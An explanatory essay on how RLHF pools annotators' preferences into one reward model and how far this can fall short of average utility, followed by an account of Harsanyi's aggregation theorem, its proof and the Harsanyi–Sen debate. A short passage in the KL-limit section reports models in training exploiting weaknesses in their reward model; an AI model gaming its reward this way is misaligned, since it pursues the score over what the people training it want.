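# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the welfare loss of RLHF: when annotators' rewards can be summed and how far pooled training can fall short

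## What does RLHF maximise, and what would a utilitarian maximise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that people can recognise but not write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact. The judgements come from many people, who often disagree. Standard RLHF fits a single scoring function to all the judgements and trains the model to produce answers that score highly.

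Utilitarians would settle a group's disagreement by working out how good each outcome is for each person, then choosing the outcome with the highest total or, for a group of fixed size, the highest average. RLHF never makes that calculation explicitly, and whether it still leads to the same choice depends on the details of the training.

### From sampled answers to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with an internet gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the pair to show the effect of "post-training", the term for everything that turns a text predictor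 into an assistant.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The resulting model can already hold a conversation, and RLHF starts from this model, called the reference policy. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can yield many different answers. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

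RLHF uses that variety by having developers sample two answers to the same prompt and show them to an annotator, a person who compares model answers for training. The annotator picks the better one. Some variants ask for rankings or numerical ratings instead, but the pairwise choice is the basic format. A single choice records which answer the annotator preferred, but not how much the difference mattered. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the format is simple but may hide the intensity of a preference.

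### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from wins and losses to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose a person attaches a utility u(x) to answer x, a number for how good the answer is by that person's lights. Then

P(x preferred to y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. The probability is one half when the utilities are equal and close to 1 when the utility of x is much higher. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how closely the person's choices follow the utilities.

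If one answer is worth 0.8 to someone and another is worth 0.5, then with β = 5 that person picks the better answer with probability σ(5 × 0.3) = σ(1.5), or about 82 times in 100. The figure falls to 57, close to chance, with β = 1 and exceeds 99 with β = 20.

The randomness in choices is useful because it lets an observer with enough repeated choices tell a mild preference from a stronger one. At β = 5, the preferred option wins 62 times in 100 when the gap is 0.1 and 82 times in 100 when it is 0.3. At β = 50, it wins more than 99 times in 100 in both cases, so the difference in strength barely shows in the data.

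Only differences in utility enter the formula. Adding a constant to all of someone's utilities changes no probability, and neither does halving every utility while doubling β. A value of β therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the scale. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, place every utility between 0 and 1. On that scale, e^β is the odds that a person picks the better answer when the gap is as wide as it can be: about 148 to 1 at β = 5. (They call β a temperature, but since higher values mean less randomness, "inverse temperature" is the more accurate name.)

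### One reward function for everyone

Developers next fit a reward function r, which gives each answer a score. They choose the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under a Bradley–Terry model. Formally, r maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of

log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If there are only two answers and x wins 70 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap r(x) − r(y) is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, which reproduces the 70% win rate exactly. The formula for r contains no β because the fit absorbs it into the scale of the rewards. In practice r is a neural network, which can also score answers that no annotator saw.

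The sum does not record who made each choice, so it treats comparisons from a thousand annotators as if one person had made them all. The result is a pooled reward model. Gölz and colleagues describe its scores as the utility function of a "mythical user", the single imaginary person whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. Developers who fit such a model are choosing a voting rule, even if they don't mean to. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that fitting one reward function to diverse sources already aggregates preferences, and does so in an opaque or flawed way.

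### Training under a KL limit

In the last step, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. Left unchecked, this would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, which is a problem when the scores are imperfect. Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and a model that optimises a proxy hard enough ends up exploiting its errors. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as the models in training grew larger and more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, so NVIDIA built a bigger reward model.

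The standard protection is to keep the trained model close to the reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)),

where π is the trained policy, π_ref the reference policy, and the sum runs over answers. It is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of one half. Moving to 90% and 10% costs 0.37 units of divergence, and moving to certainty costs 0.69. A limit of 0.37 would thus let training favour an answer nine to one but no further. An answer to which the reference policy gives zero probability stays out of reach under any finite limit.

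Most implementations replace the hard limit with a penalty. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), training maximises expected reward minus a coefficient times the KL divergence. That paper, like much of the RLHF literature, calls the coefficient β, but it is unrelated to the β of the Bradley–Terry formula, so λ is a safer letter. Gölz and colleagues use the hard limit, which lets them compare methods on equal terms, and show that the two formulations are equivalent.

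Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same destination by a shorter road. Under a KL penalty with weight λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/λ). Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = λ ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)) + a constant.

When that expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, the constant cancels because the likelihood depends only on differences in reward. The resulting formula involves only the policy, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO still treats all the comparisons as one person's. In the setting that Gölz and colleagues analyse, DPO and RLHF yield the same policy and therefore the same losses.

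### The utilitarian objective

The utilitarian calculation counts the utility of the users. The average utility of an answer x, written AvgUtil(x), is the mean utility that x gives across all users. A policy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over answers, so its average utility is also averaged over that lottery. Randomising can be a deliberate choice. Conitzer and colleagues point out that any single fixed answer to a controversial question will leave out relevant considerations from one side, so fairness is a reason to vary the answer.

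Lotteries also matter because they give utility numbers a meaning. A von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility function is one whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order as the person does. If someone is indifferent between a middling answer for certain and an even chance of a good or a bad one, the middling answer's utility lies exactly halfway between the other two. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Averaging utilities over people requires knowing how their units compare, which can't be inferred from each person's choices among lotteries. Gölz and colleagues assume a comparison by putting everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1. Annotators also compare only single answers, never lotteries, so the utilities behind their choices in a Bradley–Terry model need not be VNM utilities.

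With those assumptions granted, the two objectives differ in one place. RLHF chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(x) r(x), subject to D(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ,

where τ is the KL limit. A utilitarian under the same limit would maximise

Σ π(x) AvgUtil(x), subject to D(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ.

If there were only one user, or if all users had the same utility function u, the RLHF and utilitarian objectives would select the same policy. With enough comparisons, the fitted reward would approach βu plus a constant, and maximising that is equivalent to maximising u.

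RLHF and a utilitarian can favour different answers when users disagree. Suppose 60% of users value answer x at 0.6 and answer y at 0.5, while the other 40% value x at 0.1 and y at 0.9. The average utility is 0.40 for x and 0.66 for y, so a utilitarian picks y. At β = 5, x wins only 38% of comparisons across this population, and RLHF also favours y. More consistent annotators make the outcome worse. At β = 20, the majority expresses its slight preference much more reliably, so x wins 53% of comparisons and the fitted reward ranks x first. Training under a loose KL limit then moves the model towards x, despite its lower average utility. Better data collection of the same kind would not help, because the sample is already perfectly representative and the fitting is exact.

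### Annotators are not the users

Real samples of annotators are not perfectly representative of users. Gölz and colleagues assume that each annotator is an independent random draw from the users, so that a large enough set of comparisons reveals the true win rate of every pair of answers over the whole population. Conitzer and colleagues report that developers have recruited annotators through Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and similar services. They distinguish this group from the "stakeholder population" of everyone the system affects, and suggest drawing on the methods citizens' assemblies use to select representative members.

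Even a well-chosen annotator may not report their own utility. Developers often ask which answer is more "helpful" or less "biased", and an annotator who applies such a criterion faithfully may choose an answer they would not want as a user. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, adds fatigue, habit and the order of examples as reasons why a choice can differ from the underlying preference. A bound on lost utility that assumes random sampling and Bradley–Terry choices leaves out all of these errors and covers only the loss that pooling itself can cause.

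### Where human comparisons enter training in 2026

RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Lambert divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (where RLHF dominates) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where developers can use a program or a reference answer to check whether the model solved a mathematics problem or wrote working code. Disagreement among annotators matters for tone, style, helpfulness and the other qualities that developers still learn about by asking people, but it has little effect on whether code passes its tests.

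Leading AI companies confirm that they ask people for their preferences, but say little more. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that workers from data platforms help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's training-data disclosure for its open model Gemma 4 both list human-preference data among the post-training material. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes that most providers depend heavily on RLHF for alignment but disclose little about the process.

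According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA's Super model goes through a reinforcement-learning stage in which either an automatic verifier or a reward model scores each sample. NVIDIA then trains several specialist "teacher" models, including an alignment teacher that learns primarily by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. The final model learns from the teachers by moving its word-by-word probabilities towards theirs. The alignment teacher handles 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

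The reward models have changed too. NVIDIA now uses generative reward models, which are language models that reason about a pair of answers before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that these generalise better than traditional Bradley–Terry reward models. They are still trained to match one "ground-truth" ranking for each pair, with data from public collections such as HelpSteer3 and Arena's human votes. A theorem about Bradley–Terry fits does not necessarily apply to such a system, but the training still pools annotators' preferences, which is what motivates the theorem. A developer can also end up with pooled preferences without collecting any comparisons. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses no new human labels and takes its rewards from an existing public reward model, so the new model inherits whatever compromise among annotators is built into that reward model.

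None of this settles whether a model that people share should maximise average utility, or any weighted sum of their utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individual and social preferences meet a few conditions, the social ranking must follow such a sum, but philosophers still dispute what the result implies. Gölz and colleagues measure how far pooled training can fall short of the best achievable average utility. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of that best average to the average utility that a method achieves.

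## What does Harsanyi's theorem prove?

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived a formula for ranking risky prospects, or lotteries, on behalf of a group. Economists call the result the social aggregation theorem. It concerns a fixed set of people who each rank the same lotteries, and one further ranking that represents the group. The group's ranking might come from a planner, a parliament, or a company deciding how its chatbot should answer a question. For the chatbot, the outcomes are possible answers and the lotteries over them are policies.

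The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
2. The group's ranking satisfies the same axioms.
3. Pareto indifference holds: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group's ranking puts them level.

Choose any VNM utility functions u₁, …, uₙ for the n people, and any VNM utility function W for the group's ranking. Then there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

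W(p) = a₁u₁(p) + a₂u₂(p) + … + aₙuₙ(p) + b.

Here uᵢ(p) is the expected utility of p for person i, W is the social utility function, and the aᵢ are the weights. This is the core version of the theorem in Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), and it allows weights of any sign. Conversely, if W is a weighted sum of this kind, any two lotteries between which everyone is indifferent have the same social utility.

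Addition does not appear in any of the assumptions. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that the additive structure "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". The proof is short and shows where this structure comes from.

### The axioms in words

Two of the four expected-utility axioms are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that any two lotteries can be compared, with ties allowed. Transitivity means that if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.

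Independence requires the ranking of two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed with a third. Suppose p is better than q. Then a gamble that yields p if a coin lands heads and r if it lands tails must be better than the same gamble with q in place of p, whatever lottery r is and however biased the coin. The usual defence is that r is equally likely in both gambles, so it gives no reason to change the ranking.

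Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value. If p is better than q and q is better than r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q because p is likely enough, and another is worse than q because r is likely enough. So however bad r is, a gamble on p with a small enough chance of r is still better than q.

Given the ordinary rules for combining probabilities, a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when it has a VNM utility function. The proof uses only one property of such functions, which is that they respect mixtures:

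u(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λu(p) + (1 − λ)u(q),

where λp + (1 − λ)q is the gamble that yields p with probability λ and q otherwise.

Pareto indifference is the only assumption that connects the group's ranking to anybody's preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk read it as a form of ethical individualism, because it leaves no room for what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". It sounds undemanding, since unanimous indifference between two single outcomes is rare. Lotteries change that. With two people and a handful of outcomes, it is often possible to tune the probabilities until both people are indifferent, and each such pair of lotteries puts a constraint on W. (Everyone must also agree on what the probabilities are, an assumption with troubles of its own.)

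### The proof

Harsanyi's proof was longer than necessary. The version below follows Coulhon and Mongin (1989), *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*.

Each lottery p maps to a point U(p) = (u₁(p), …, uₙ(p)), the list of everyone's expected utilities. With two people, this is a point in the plane. K is the set of all these points. Because individual utilities respect mixtures, a gamble on two lotteries maps to a point on the line segment between theirs. K is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

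Two lotteries that map to the same point leave everyone indifferent, so by Pareto indifference they have the same social utility. Social utility therefore depends only on the point, and we can write W(p) = F(U(p)) for some function F on K. Nothing else about the lottery affects it, including who wins in which outcome and whether people's fortunes rise and fall together.

**Show that F respects mixtures.** Take two points in K, X = U(p) and Y = U(q). Then

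F(λX + (1 − λ)Y) = F(U(λp + (1 − λ)q)) = W(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λW(p) + (1 − λ)W(q) = λF(X) + (1 − λ)F(Y).

The opening equality holds because individual utilities respect mixtures, and the step that splits W in two holds because social utility does.

**F is affine.** If a function's value at every point between two others is the matching weighted average of its values at those two points, its graph is straight over a line and flat, possibly tilted, over a plane. Coulhon and Mongin make this rigorous by shifting a point from the interior of K to the origin and subtracting the value of F there. The shifted function scales in proportion along every ray from the origin, so it extends to a linear function on the whole space. Shifting back adds a constant. So F(X) = a₁X₁ + … + aₙXₙ + b, and substituting U(p) for X gives the theorem.

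According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's proof relied on an unstated assumption that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another, so that Ann can have her favourite outcome whatever Bob gets. The philosopher Michael Resnik spotted this in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless in ethics, where we can imagine any case we like. It matters more for a model that must give everybody the same answer, because giving Ann her favourite answer means giving it to Bob too, however he rates it. The proof above never uses the assumption, because K can have any convex shape.

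### Three answers and two people

Suppose a chatbot can give one of three answers to a controversial question. Answer x suits Ann perfectly and Bob not at all, answer y does the reverse, and answer z is a compromise. With Ann's utility listed first and Bob's second, the utilities are (1, 0) for x, (0, 1) for y and (0.5, 0.5) for z.

A coin flip between x and y gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. Answer z gives each of them 0.5 for certain. Both are therefore indifferent between z and the coin flip, and by Pareto indifference W(z) equals the social utility of the coin flip. Since W respects mixtures,

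W(z) = ½W(x) + ½W(y).

If a developer sets W(x) = 10 and W(y) = 4, then W(z) must be 7. The compromise can never score higher than both partisan answers. The two 0.5s already include any value that Ann or Bob places on balance, and the developer may not add a bonus for it.

Two more answers show where the plus sign comes from. Let answer t delight both people, at (1, 1), and let answer o be useless to both, at (0, 0). A coin flip between t and o gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a coin flip between x and y. The two gambles must have the same social utility, so W(t) + W(o) = W(x) + W(y). Setting the arbitrary zero at W(o) = 0 leaves

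W(t) = W(x) + W(y).

Pleasing both people is worth the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk base their whole proof on this comparison, with fruit as their example. In a lottery between t and o, Ann and Bob win or lose together, whereas in a lottery between x and y, exactly one of them wins. Neither person prefers one lottery to the other, so the group must rank the two equally.

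### Why maximin fails the conditions

Maximin is the principle of judging an arrangement by how well it treats the worst-off person. Philosophers associate it with John Rawls. There are two ways to extend it to lotteries, and the table gives the example's score under each.

| Lottery | Ann expects | Bob expects | Expected value of the lower utility | Lower of the two expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
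| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip between x and y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Maximin over outcomes scores each answer by the lower of its two utilities, then averages these scores over the lottery. The result is an expected value, so the rule satisfies all four axioms. But it ranks z above the coin flip because the coin flip always leaves someone with nothing. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between z and the coin flip, so the rule violates Pareto indifference.

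Maximin over expected utilities scores a lottery by the lower of the two people's expected utilities. Pareto indifference now holds, because the score depends only on those expected utilities. But independence fails, because adding the same chance of the same answer to two lotteries can reverse their ranking. For example, a lottery that gives x with 90% probability and y with 10% scores 0.1, while y for certain scores 0. Mixing each half and half with x turns the first into a 95–5 lottery, which scores 0.05, and the second into an even coin flip, which scores 0.5.

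This doesn't refute maximin, but its defenders have to give up independence, and doing so has some appeal. If x and y are equally good, many people think tossing a coin is fairer than just picking x, but independence implies that the coin toss is no better than either. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list denying independence among the viable ways to resist the theorem.

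A ranking that breaks Pareto indifference only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) relaxes the condition so that W may differ by up to ε between lotteries that leave everyone indifferent. The relaxed condition holds if and only if some weighted sum stays within ε/2 of W for every lottery. For maximin over outcomes, with all five answers x, y, z, t and o available, the largest violation is the gap of 0.5 between z and the coin flip, so some weighted sum must come within 0.25 of W. One such sum is 0.5 times Ann's utility plus 0.5 times Bob's, minus 0.25. An error of 0.25 is large here, because social utility runs only from 0 to 1. The result is reassuring for rankings with small violations of Pareto indifference, but we can learn little from it about rankings that depart from the condition on principle.

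### The sign of the weights

Pareto indifference alone permits some unpleasant rankings. For example, if W is Ann's utility minus Bob's, W ranks two options equally whenever Ann and Bob are both indifferent between them, but it also counts every harm to Bob as a benefit. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) applies the theorem to AI agents that serve several people and deliberately keeps this weak condition, so that when everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the aggregate can prefer the option the sociopath likes less.

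Anyone who finds negative weights unacceptable can strengthen the condition. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses the standard results into one page:

- Under semistrong Pareto, if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the group. There are then weights that are all zero or more.
- Strong Pareto adds that if, in such a case, at least one person strictly prefers p, then the group strictly prefers p too. There are then weights that are all positive.

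Weak Pareto, an alternative condition, is weaker than it seems because it applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option to another. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) gives a counterexample with two people, one of whom is indifferent between all options. Weak Pareto then never applies, so it permits a social ranking that exactly reverses the other person's. Even with a million users, the condition never applies if one of them is indifferent between all options.

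### When the weights are unique

The theorem guarantees that some weights exist, but many sets of weights may describe the same ranking. Coulhon and Mongin show that, for given utility functions, the weights are unique if and only if, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

With only x, y and z on offer, neither Ann nor Bob has such a pair, because whatever Ann gains Bob loses. Suppose again that W(x) = 10 and W(y) = 4. Weights of 10 for Ann and 4 for Bob with no constant give these values, but so do weights of 6 and 0 with a constant of 4, and weights of 5 and −1 with a constant of 5. The values therefore don't determine whether the developer ignores Bob. Adding the useless answer o, with W(o) = 0, leaves 10 and 4 as the only possible weights, because Ann prefers x to o while Bob is indifferent, and Bob prefers y to o while Ann is indifferent.

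De Meyer and Mongin proved that under strong Pareto there is always a set of weights that are all positive, though other sets that include zero or negative weights may also work. This corrects Coulhon and Mongin's 1989 claim that strong Pareto could hold even when every available set included a zero or negative weight. In the example with x, y and z, the weights 10 and 4 work, and so do 5 and −1.

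The weights are not unique when users greatly outnumber answers. Ten answers to a prompt allow at most nine independent utility functions, so with a million users almost all the weights are redundant. If tastes vary enough, Pareto indifference also places no restriction on the social ranking, because no two different lotteries over the ten answers leave all million users indifferent. Any social ranking that satisfies the expected-utility axioms is then a weighted sum of the users' utilities, possibly with negative weights. Semistrong and strong Pareto do restrict the ranking, because each rules out rankings that require negative weights.

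### What the theorem leaves open

Even unique weights depend on the units of the individual utilities. Doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves the ranking unchanged. Rescaling the utilities can make any set of positive weights equal, and Harsanyi later proposed this. Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies that choice of units. The sum still needs comparable units, as Harsanyi acknowledged in a late dictionary article, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). The zero points don't matter, since they only affect the constant b.

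The theorem also covers only one set of preferences at a time. If Bob changes his mind about z, it guarantees weights for the new set but does not connect them to the old ones. Coulhon and Mongin explain that the theorem also cannot express the requirement that everyone count equally, because this requirement compares two sets of preferences: swapping Ann's and Bob's utility functions should make no difference. They therefore prove a different theorem about rules that assign a social utility function to every possible list of individual ones. If the social utility of an outcome depends only on the utility numbers people attach to it, in the same way for every list, the weights are the same for every list. Adding strong Pareto and the swapping condition makes the weights equal and positive, but someone still has to supply utility numbers in comparable units.

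Within a single situation, though, Pitis notes that the weights must be the same in every state an agent might face, so they cannot vary with the subject. A chatbot company might count Ann's utility double on medical questions and Bob's double on legal ones, where each kind makes up half the traffic. Suppose a change to the model makes medical answers 0.1 better for Ann and legal answers 0.1 worse for her, and does not affect Bob. Ann's gain and loss cancel out, so both of them are indifferent to the change. But the company's formula counts her gain as 0.2 and her loss as 0.1, so it scores the change as an improvement, which violates Pareto indifference.

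The theorem leaves open whether the utilities in the sum measure how well people's lives go, and this question is the source of the longest dispute about it.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had another argument, which does give equal weights. He sketched it in a note, *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953), and repeated it in the 1955 paper, so the two arguments are easy to confuse. He imagined an observer choosing between social arrangements without knowing which member of society he will be. The observer has the same chance of being anyone and takes on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.

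Mongin and Pivato set out three premises. The observer satisfies the expected-utility axioms when he ranks lotteries over who he will be and what will happen. Society should rank arrangements as he would if he had an equal chance of being each person. And when he imagines being Ann, he ranks things exactly as Ann does. Social utility is then

W(p) = (1/n)(u₁(p) + … + uₙ(p)),

the average utility. The weight of 1/n is simply the observer's chance of being each person. In the three-answer example he expects 0.5 from x, from y and from z, so he is indifferent among them. The aggregation theorem, by contrast, allows weights of 10 and 4, which favour x.

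Harsanyi thought this argument revealed more about morality, but that the aggregation theorem rested on "much weaker—almost trivial—philosophical assumptions". Critics have challenged the argument's extra assumptions. Rawls also had people choose behind a veil of ignorance, but he rejected both the equal probabilities and the use of expected utility. He argued that people would follow maximin, which would lead them to pick z in the example. Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions.

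The need for empathy is another weak point, because the observer has to compare being Ann with answer x to being Bob with answer y. Those comparisons put everyone's utilities in the same units. Without them the equal weights are meaningless, because halving Ann's utilities and doubling her weight from 1/n to 2/n leaves the total unchanged. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can make all of these comparisons, since Alice can imagine some of what it was like to be Cleopatra but presumably not all of it.

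Observers may also disagree. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, replaced the equal chances with the observer's own subjective probabilities and found that each set of probabilities yields a different social ranking, with no obvious way to choose among them. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik had pointed out in 1968 that the expected-utility axioms commit the observer to some particular attitude to risk. That attitude is a matter of temperament, so even with equal chances, two equally impartial observers can rank the same arrangements differently.

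## Is Harsanyi's weighted sum the same as utilitarian welfare?

Later authors filled the gap in Harsanyi's original proof, so the lasting disagreements concern his assumptions and his last step, in which he called the resulting formula utilitarian. Utilitarians add up welfare, meaning how well off people are, whereas the theorem adds up VNM utilities, which are numbers recovered from the way people rank lotteries. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that Harsanyi had given no reason to treat the two as the same quantity, and John Weymark later formalized the argument.

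### Welfare and its square root

Suppose we can measure Ann's and Bob's welfare on a common scale, and each person's VNM utility is the square root of their welfare. Welfare and utility then rank sure outcomes for a person in the same order, but the differences between outcomes are not the same size on the two scales. Going from welfare 1 to 4 is a gain of 3, and going from 4 to 9 is a gain of 5, but each step adds 1 to utility. People with such utilities are cautious. Ann is indifferent between welfare 4 for certain and a coin flip between 9 and 1, although the flip would give her 5 on average.

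| Welfare of Ann and Bob | Total welfare | Total VNM utility |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 10 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| (4.5, 4.5) | 9 | 2.12 + 2.12 = 4.24 |

A utilitarian prefers (9, 1) to (4.5, 4.5), while Harsanyi's sum with equal weights ranks them the other way round. Unequal weights don't fix this, because any weights that put (9, 1) above (4.5, 4.5) put (1, 9) below it. The social ranking here meets every condition of the theorem, but in terms of welfare it is prioritarian, meaning that a gain counts for more the worse off the recipient is.

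In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen (1976) imagines a judge comparing two states of society. Two people have welfare 2 and 5 in state x, and 0 and 10 in state y. Total welfare is higher in y, but the judge prefers x because it is more equal. If the judge's rankings of gambles over being one person or the other satisfy the expected-utility axioms, those rankings also generate utility numbers. In Sen's example, these are 4 and 7 in x, and 0 and 10 in y. The sum is now higher in x, 11 against 10, but only because the new numbers already include the judge's dislike of inequality. Sen calls them V-values and sees "no obligation to talk about V-values only" when the subject is welfare.

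Weymark's worry in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) goes further because it concerns the addition itself. The expected-utility axioms describe which lotteries a person prefers, and expected utility is just one way to assign numbers to that ranking. If all utilities are positive and we square the expected utility of every lottery, each person's ranking stays the same, but the social formula becomes a weighted sum of the square roots of the new numbers. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote Weymark's conclusion that "the use of such representations is arbitrary".

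### What each reply has to assume

Harsanyi never accepted the distinction between VNM utility and welfare. In a 1977 rejoinder, he said Sen would have us choose policies by a weighted sum of VNM utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare, and he dismissed this as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". His reply assumes that a person's attitude to gambles correctly measures how much is at stake for them. In the square-root case, Harsanyi would have to say that 9 and 1 were never the true welfare levels. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) suggests that Harsanyi may have been an operationalist, someone who holds that a concept has definite content only if there is a way to measure it. She thinks that standard is too strict, because physicists cannot define "mass" by measurement without relying on other theoretical terms, such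 as "force".

We understand what it is for one outcome to be better for Ann than another, but John Broome, in a passage that Greaves quotes, doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better. We can use lotteries to supply one by defining the size of each improvement as the difference in VNM utility. This assumes that the weight a gain carries under risk is its true size, so nobody can be cautious about welfare itself. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that Broome and Mathias Risse drew attention to a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but still finds their proposal inadequate as a normative argument.

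Fleurbaey and Mongin grant Sen an independent measure of welfare and try to show that it must coincide with VNM utility anyway. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare and has not yet thought about risk. Their main assumption is that she can extend her ranking to lotteries while satisfying both the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference. In the square-root case she can't:

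1. The outcomes (9, 1) and (1, 9) both total 10, so she ranks them equally. By independence, a coin flip between them is exactly as good as either.
2. The flip gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 2 each, and so does (4, 4) for certain. Both are indifferent, so by Pareto indifference she must be too.
3. She therefore has to rank (4, 4), which totals 8, level with (9, 1), which totals 10. That contradicts her own principle.

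The general proof has the same structure. Write wᵢ for person i's welfare and suppose that each VNM utility uᵢ is some increasing function fᵢ of it. The utilitarian's ranking of certain outcomes follows the sum of the wᵢ, and by Harsanyi's theorem it also follows a weighted sum of the uᵢ, with weights bᵢ. So there must be an increasing function f such that

f(w₁ + … + wₙ) = b₁f₁(w₁) + … + bₙfₙ(wₙ)

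for every attainable combination of welfare levels. If welfare varies continuously and freely enough, only straight-line functions satisfy this equation. Each person's VNM utility is then their welfare, apart from the choice of zero and unit. It follows that anyone whose social ranking meets Harsanyi's conditions, utilitarian or not, ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

"Freely enough" is a mild condition for private goods, because throwing away Ann's share changes only her welfare. It is demanding for goods that everyone shares, such as a single chatbot answer given to all users, because it then requires that no two people be alike. Fleurbaey and Mongin relax the condition in an appendix, but the weights may then not be unique and can have any sign.

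The assumption about extending the ranking matters more. A utilitarian who thinks Ann and Bob are too cautious could rank lotteries by expected total welfare. She would value the flip at 10 and (4, 4) at 8. Her ranking satisfies all the expected-utility axioms and violates only Pareto indifference, because it overrides Ann's and Bob's attitudes to risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that someone may reject the Pareto or expected-utility conditions on their merits, and they cite an earlier paper by Fleurbaey that questions the Pareto principle under risk. Their answer to Sen therefore works only for utilitarians who defer to people's own rankings of lotteries.

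Greaves denies that there was an independent measure of well-being before decision theory. She compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. We all know which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't decide between them. She argues that the meaning of "well-being" was similarly unsettled, and that Harsanyi legitimately made it precise by choosing one of the meanings the older usage allowed. Her argument assumes that the VNM scale was among those meanings and that no rival scale clearly fits usage better. She considers counting the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, or using whatever physical quantity underlies happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. She replies that neither has any particular connection to how much a change matters. She calls her conclusion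 tentative and concedes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

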